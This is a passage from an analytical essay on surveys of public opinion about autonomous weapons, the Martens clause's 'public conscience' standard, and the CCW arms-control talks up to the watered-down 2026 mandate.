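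The scenario's use of a terrorist enemy was a possible weakness, since people may accept almost anything against terrorists. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, now with Anja Dahlmann, tested this in *Mind over Metal*, a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of error and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's February 2026 announcement of the results, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Accuracy therefore matters to people outside the United States too, and when the enemy is a state as well as when it is a terrorist group.

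### Polls for the campaign and for Gallup

The campaign's preferred figures come from the market research company Ipsos, which surveyed 18,795 adults in late 2018 for Human Rights Watch and the campaign. Ipsos's *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports that 61% opposed using autonomous weapons in war, 22% were in favour and 17% were unsure. The campaign commissioned another poll in 28 countries in December 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that 62% were opposed and 21% in favour.

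An earlier Ipsos poll, from January 2017, had found 56% opposed in 23 countries. (Ipsos named no client in its release, *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, so the campaign may not have commissioned the poll.) In *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019), Human Rights Watch took the rise from 56% to 61% as a sign that public sentiment was "hardening". But Ipsos had slightly revised the question and added three countries. Opposition had also risen by 24 points in China and fallen by 10 in Russia in less than two years, which suggests that the samples differed or that people held their opinions loosely. The fairer comparison is between 2018 and 2020, because Ipsos asked the same question both times, and opposition changed by one point.

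Ipsos warned that its samples in ten of the 26 countries were richer and better connected than the general population. One of these was India, the most supportive country in 2018, with 50% in favour. Ipsos also introduced its question by saying that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of the weapons, which may have made some people warier.

Ipsos asked the opponents to choose their reasons from a list. In 2018, 66% of them agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line "because machines should not be allowed to kill", 54% that they would be unaccountable and 45% that they would suffer technical failures. The opponents who chose the moral objection made up about 40% of everyone surveyed. People given a list can easily tick a moral principle that they wouldn't have thought of themselves, which may be why accountability was a much more common reason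 here than in the comments Rosendorf and his colleagues collected.

In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report a Gallup poll conducted with the non-profit Special Competitive Studies Project. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. Respondents opposed the United States developing autonomous weapons that use AI by 48% to 39%. If other countries developed them first, 53% would favour US development and 32% would oppose it, with strong support roughly doubling to 25%.

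The Gallup result supports Horowitz's view that opinion depends on circumstances. It is weaker evidence about conscience, since a person can think a weapon is wrong and still not want a rival to be the only one who has it. A government that polled voters on only the first question could misjudge what they would accept in an arms race.

The main results for Americans are as follows.

| Survey | What people judged | Opposed | In favour |
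|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | The trend toward using the weapons in war | 55% | 26% |
| Horowitz, published 2016 | A version of Carpenter's question | 48% | 38% |
| Ipsos, January 2017 | Use in war | about 45% | 34% |
| Ipsos, late 2018 | Use in war, slightly reworded | 52% | 24% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Development by the United States | 48% | 39% |

Opponents outnumbered supporters in every survey but were a majority in only two. The questions and samples differ too much for the figures to show a trend. Differences by sex and age also varied between surveys. Men were slightly more opposed than women in Carpenter's survey, but in Ipsos's 2017 poll 45% of American men favoured the weapons, compared with 23% of women. Older people were less supportive than younger people in the Ipsos polls but more supportive in Gallup's.

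### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

Most of these polls cover only autonomous weapons, so they can't separate unease about killing from unease about automation. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked about six military uses of AI that differ in both lethality and automation. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them between late January and early March 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation paid for the survey.

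Respondents rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The three non-lethal uses were analysing satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The three lethal uses were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the fully autonomous defence system had the lowest rating.

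Although the defence system came last, its average rating was above the scale's midpoint of 4 in eight of the nine countries, including Germany (4.15) and Italy (4.65). The exception was the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The wording probably helped, because a system that defends against enemy units sounds better than one that hunts people. The six uses also differ in more than lethality and automation, since recommending a safe way out of a battle is an appealing task whoever does it.

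The same respondents also rated some general principles, and these answers were much closer to the campaign's position. British respondents averaged 6.13 out of 7, and Germans 6.17, for the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Yet both publics gave middling ratings to a system that makes such decisions. Nearly a quarter of the British sample did not rate the defence system, while only 7% gave no answer on the principle. People seem surer of the principle than of what it implies for a particular weapon, which helps explain why Carpenter and Rosendorf got such different impressions of the public.

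Jungherr and colleagues also measured how well people's general attitudes predict their ratings. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no relation to support for the six uses combined (a standardised coefficient of −0.02, where 0 means no relation). The relation was clearer for the autonomous defence system alone, at −0.17. Believing that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor in both cases, at 0.63 and 0.74. These are correlations from a single survey, but they suggest that the moral objection applies mainly to machines that kill by themselves, not to military AI in general.

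### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In late February 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the AI company Anthropic to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute gave pollsters a new reason to ask about autonomous weapons.

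The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, commissioned a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% thought they must give the military full access. More Democrats (58%) than Republicans (43%) favoured allowing restrictions. Penalising Anthropic was government overreach according to 47% of respondents and necessary for national security according to 29%.

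Two polls followed in March. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters, nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults as *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The group was hardly neutral, since one of its vice presidents had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's decision.

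These polls are weak evidence of public opinion on autonomous weapons. Several questions combine the weapons with domestic surveillance, which many people would oppose for different reasons, and others ask who should set the limits. A voter could back Anthropic because she dislikes Hegseth, or because she thinks a company has the right to choose its customers. The Pentagon wasn't openly defending the weapons either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", DW reported.

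The most useful question came from ITIF, which asked about the weapons directly and offered a middle option. It found that 49% of respondents supported research on AI-controlled weapons but not their deployment, and only 21% favoured deployment. Carpenter's 2013 survey offered no such option. Gallup asked only about development, so someone who wanted the United States to research these weapons but never field them could have answered either way.

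## The argument in arms-control talks, 2014 to 2026

Carpenter took her survey to Geneva in May 2014, when states held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a United Nations treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the one on blinding lasers. She spoke at a side event as a consultant to Article 36, a British group that belonged to the campaign.

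In the talks, opponents of a ban argued that public opinion was too fickle, divided and easily manipulated to serve as a legal standard, as Carpenter recounted on Good Authority. They also suspected that it reflected self-interest or hype more than moral principle. Carpenter took no position on how much the Martens clause should count. She argued that if diplomats were going to invoke the public conscience, somebody should measure it, and that it was possible to test whether it rests on humanitarian principles. Her main evidence was the respondents' written comments, such as "It's sick," which she took as signs of the moral shock she thought the clause's drafters had in mind.

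The comments are better evidence against the charge of hype than against the charge of fickleness. They record the reasons people gave over three days in May 2013, but not how long those people would stand by them. Horowitz's experiment later gave the sceptics some support on fickleness.

### Human Rights Watch prefers open letters to polls

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded and coordinated the campaign, devoted a 2018 report to the Martens clause. *Heed the Call*, written with Harvard's human rights clinic, argued that autonomous weapons would violate both of the clause's moral standards. The report said they would violate the principles of humanity because a machine feels no compassion and cannot grasp the value of the life it ends, and the public conscience because so many people, experts and governments objected to them.

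Human Rights Watch cited Carpenter's survey, the 2017 Ipsos poll and two other polls. In one, of about 1,000 Belgians, 60% wanted their country to support a ban and 23% did not. In the other, a 2015 online survey of more than 1,000 people from 54 countries, 56% opposed autonomous weapons, and 34% of all respondents rejected them because they believed humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Human Rights Watch also repeated Carpenter's shaky figure for active-duty troops, whom it described as people with first-hand knowledge of war. It wrote that opposition was roughly equal across age groups, whereas Carpenter had reported that age helped predict it.

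But Human Rights Watch did not think polls were enough. It wrote that answers depend on the question and that people can give them without any moral reflection. It held that experts' open letters and statements "reflect conscience even better than surveys do", because experts have often thought about the subject at length. Its examples included a letter from more than 20 Nobel peace laureates, a declaration by more than 160 religious leaders and a letter from more than 3,500 AI and robotics researchers.

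The signatories had probably thought harder about autonomous weapons than Carpenter's respondents had, but their letters can't show how experts in general divide, because a letter records only the people who agree with it. The laureates' letter was also not independent of the campaign. The Pugwash Conferences, which signed it, and the Nobel Women's Initiative, which had helped to organise it, both sat on the campaign's steering committee. The AI researchers' letter, in the passages that Human Rights Watch quotes, warns mainly of an arms race and of weapons that become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". That is a good reason to want a treaty, but it is a prediction about security more than a statement of conscience, and Carpenter had at least tried to separate the two.

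Human Rights Watch also counted governments' views as part of the public conscience. By April 2018, 26 states had called for a ban and more than 100 for a legally binding instrument. Nearly every state that spoke at that month's CCW meeting also stressed human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch treated this as near-agreement on a ban, because a rule requiring human control would forbid weapons that operate without it. That inference holds only if states mean the same thing by "control". Greece, one of the governments it quoted, wanted operators to stay "on the loop", which could allow a supervised weapon to fire without anyone's approval.

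### What the Martens clause does in law

On the narrow reading, the Martens clause only preserves customary law. It is a reminder that an act is not legal merely because no treaty forbids it. The United States took this view at the CCW meeting in 2015, saying the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon". But it accepted that the clause's principles were relevant to moral discussion of automation in war. Human Rights Watch objected that the clause lists humanity and conscience separately from established custom. If humanity and conscience were only parts of custom, listing them would be redundant, and lawyers normally try to give every term in a text some meaning.

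On the narrow reading, a survey has almost no legal weight, because customary law comes from what states do and what they believe the law requires. Even if 90% of the world's population opposed autonomous weapons, their opposition would count only once governments adopted it as their own view of the law.

On the broad reading, conscience is itself a source of law, so a weapon that offends it is unlawful even without a treaty. Surveys could then help decide whether a weapon is lawful, and their flaws would become legal problems. The philosopher Robert Sparrow listed several of these flaws in 2017 on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). He was a founding member of the scientists' committee that helped start the campaign, so he had little reason to dismiss public opposition. He wrote that the relevant public is the whole world, which nobody can reliably poll. He added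 that answers change with the wording, few people know much about the weapons, and opinion can shift so fast that nobody could say what the law was. Among Americans, opposition was 55% in Carpenter's survey and 48% in Horowitz's, so if a majority were the test, the same weapon would have been unlawful according to only the first.

The jurist Antonio Cassese took a position between these two. He thought that where a rule of humanitarian law is in doubt, lawyers should interpret it in keeping with humanity and the public conscience. A survey might then support a strict interpretation of the rule against excessive civilian harm, but it could not outlaw a weapon. This reading gives the words some legal effect without allowing opinion polls to create law, and it seems the most plausible of the three.

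The campaign did not need to settle the legal question, because a group seeking a new treaty can persuade governments without proving that the weapons are already illegal. The International Committee of the Red Cross acknowledged the legal dispute in 2018 but observed that concerns of conscience had led states to negotiate weapons treaties in the past. Even under the narrow reading, a survey can be used as ordinary political evidence in favor of a treaty.

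### A sum of opinions or a shared judgement

The Duck of Minerva reader who preferred the beliefs of states to surveys also argued that the common sense of the group matters, rather than "aggregated individual opinions". He said any one person's views reflect that common sense only imperfectly. Carpenter replied that the clause was meant to capture people's gut sense of right and wrong, which may be irrational but is part of what makes them human.

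Sparrow later worked out a similar objection in more detail. He distinguished "the conscience of the public", which is a sum of opinions, from "the public conscience", which is what a society concludes after open debate. Debate requires people to give each other reasons, which he thought draws them away from narrow self-interest. He also did not want to leave the matter to experts, noting that those with the best claim to expertise on new weapons tend to come from the powerful countries developing them and are often close to the armed forces.

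Which surveys are relevant depends on whether the clause refers to gut sense or considered judgement. If it refers to gut sense, Carpenter's plain question was roughly the right one, and the arguments Horowitz gave his respondents interfered with measuring it. If it refers to considered judgement, Carpenter asked before her respondents had considered the arguments, and Horowitz's respondents heard only one side. A deliberative poll, in which a random sample hears both sides and discusses them before answering, would come closer to measuring considered judgement.

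Carpenter's reply also fits poorly with what she told diplomats a year later, when she defended public opposition by pointing to the moral arguments behind it. The later defence is better, because a revulsion that nobody can support with reasons is a weak basis for a treaty. People once recoiled from the dissection of corpses, for example, and many changed their minds when they heard what it was for.

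### Christopher Ford's case against a ban

Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, made one of the fullest official arguments against a ban in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020). He does not discuss the Martens clause, and he addresses public opposition only by blaming the campaign's imagery. He asks who wouldn't oppose killer robots if the term means Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Carpenter's 2013 test of the label had already made such imagery an unlikely explanation for most of the opposition.

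Ford's other arguments are stronger. He doubts that anyone can define the weapons well enough to ban them. A sea mine triggered by the sound of a particular submarine already attacks without a further human decision, and a fighter pilot who pulls the trigger may be relying entirely on software to know what is out there. Ford concludes that human judgement in designing and deploying a weapon may matter more than control at the moment of firing. He also argues that whether machines make correct decisions is an empirical question that tests could answer. Carpenter agrees that the question is empirical, but she and Ford disagree about what to do until it is answered.

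Ford argues that even a well-defined ban would be hard to verify. Inspectors would need the source code of the most advanced weapons, which no state would hand over, and a government could change the software the day after an inspection. It could also keep a communications link to headquarters, where another computer would approve each attack. Sauer (2016) argues for a ban in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* but concedes much of this, because switching a weapon to full autonomy may only require changing a software setting.

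Without verification, Ford expects a ban to restrain only scrupulous governments. Russia and Syria had used chemical weapons even though they belonged to a treaty with inspections. Campaigners could not restrain the other governments, because those most likely to cheat are the least exposed to public pressure. This is a serious problem for arguments that rely on the public conscience, since even a perfect survey measures pressure that affects only some governments. Gallup's 2025 poll suggests that many Americans share Ford's worry about rivals.

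Ford's argument proves less than he suggests. The United States belongs to the convention against biological weapons, which has no verification system, and Ford himself says the country is bound by its terms. The lack of inspections is therefore not always a reason to refuse a treaty. Whether it is depends on how much a state would lose if others cheated, and Ford does not estimate that loss for autonomous weapons.

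### Twelve years of meetings

States discussed autonomous weapons at three informal CCW meetings between 2014 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. Human Rights Watch wanted the group's members to agree in November 2018 to negotiate a ban and to finish the negotiations by the end of 2019. The members instead agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019. Ford called this real progress and asked critics to give the group time.

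Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a non-binding resolution. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. It asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. A second resolution passed in 2024 by 166 votes to 3 and led to consultations in New York the following May. Russia voted against both. The United States voted for the first but against a further resolution in late 2025.

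In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a text that could serve as a basis for future rules. The Dutch government, whose diplomat chaired the talks, welcomed it as a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, thought Russia and the United States had heavily weakened the text. The CCW's review conference in November was to decide what to do next.

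### How the consensus rule weakened the 2026 text

Nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler 2026). Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed such talks. The CCW has 128 parties, so if all the supporters belonged to it, they made up about three-quarters of the membership. But the CCW decides by consensus, which in practice gives every party a veto.

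Russia used its veto from the first day, when it objected to the agenda. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States then proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two European Union diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

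*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed and describes how the proposal changed.

| Time | The proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with weaker alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
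| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia had the stronger bargaining position because it could accept a failed conference, which would bring no new rules. The countries that wanted rules would get nothing if the conference failed, and a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they softened their position in the last hours because they feared this. Russian diplomats were therefore able to reject the word "negotiate" at two in the morning and get a weaker text by half past three.

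Løvold's headline blames Russia and the United States, but the objections he describes from the final night are Russian. The United States had made its resistance clear earlier in the week. Since Russia was willing to block the text, other reluctant governments didn't have to, and nobody can tell from the outcome how many of them would have blocked it alone.

Under the final decision, the expert group is to report in 2028 on an instrument whose legal status is undecided. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, also welcomed states' new mandate to begin drafting. The campaign lamented a "watered-down mandate",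 and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay put civilians at risk. The ICRC (2026), which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them.

Nakamitsu has a point, because a mandate to draft something goes further than the optional guidelines the United States had proposed. But the campaign also describes the text accurately. The drafting must proceed by consensus, so Russia and the United States will still have a veto in 2028.

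### Precedent and the burden of proof in practice

The talks give limited support to Carpenter's claim that precedent favours caution. Many states evidently regard early restriction as normal, since nearly 100 governments were willing to negotiate binding rules before the weapons were in wide use. It is less clear whether this group has grown. The number of states calling for an outright ban rose from 14 in Sauer's 2016 count to 26 in 2018, but Human Rights Watch already counted more than 100 in favour of some binding instrument that year.

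The CCW's procedure puts the burden of proof on the critics, whatever precedent suggests about who ought to bear it, because they have to persuade every government and any government that wants the weapons can refuse. The blinding-laser protocol passed under the same rule, but Sauer shared earlier doubts about comparing autonomous weapons to blinding lasers, partly because companies are developing the technology behind autonomous weapons anyway. The outcome in 2026 is what one would expect if he was right.

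There are also precedents for getting around the veto. After the CCW failed to deal adequately with landmines, and later with cluster munitions, willing states wrote their own treaties outside it, in 1997 and 2008. Løvold wants them to do the same for autonomous weapons. Russia could not block such a treaty, but it wouldn't have to join it either, so Ford's objection would still apply.

The record contains much less evidence about the influence of public opinion. Governments that wanted a treaty had their own reasons too, such as fear of an arms race or of falling behind richer militaries. The Pope, the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general were also pressing them. No similar negotiation took place without public opposition, so there is none to compare this one with.

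Government positions often don't match public opinion, which suggests that opinion doesn't drive them directly. British respondents gave the autonomous defence system its lowest rating in the nine-country survey of 2026, yet diplomats named Britain among the states resisting binding rules. The United States changed its vote in the General Assembly between 2023 and 2025, and a new administration is a likelier cause than any change in American opinion recorded in polls. Public unease may still have helped put the subject on the agenda. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said in the last hours in Geneva that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. To trace the effect of public opinion, a researcher would need to know how governments arrived at such instructions, and governments seldom publish that.
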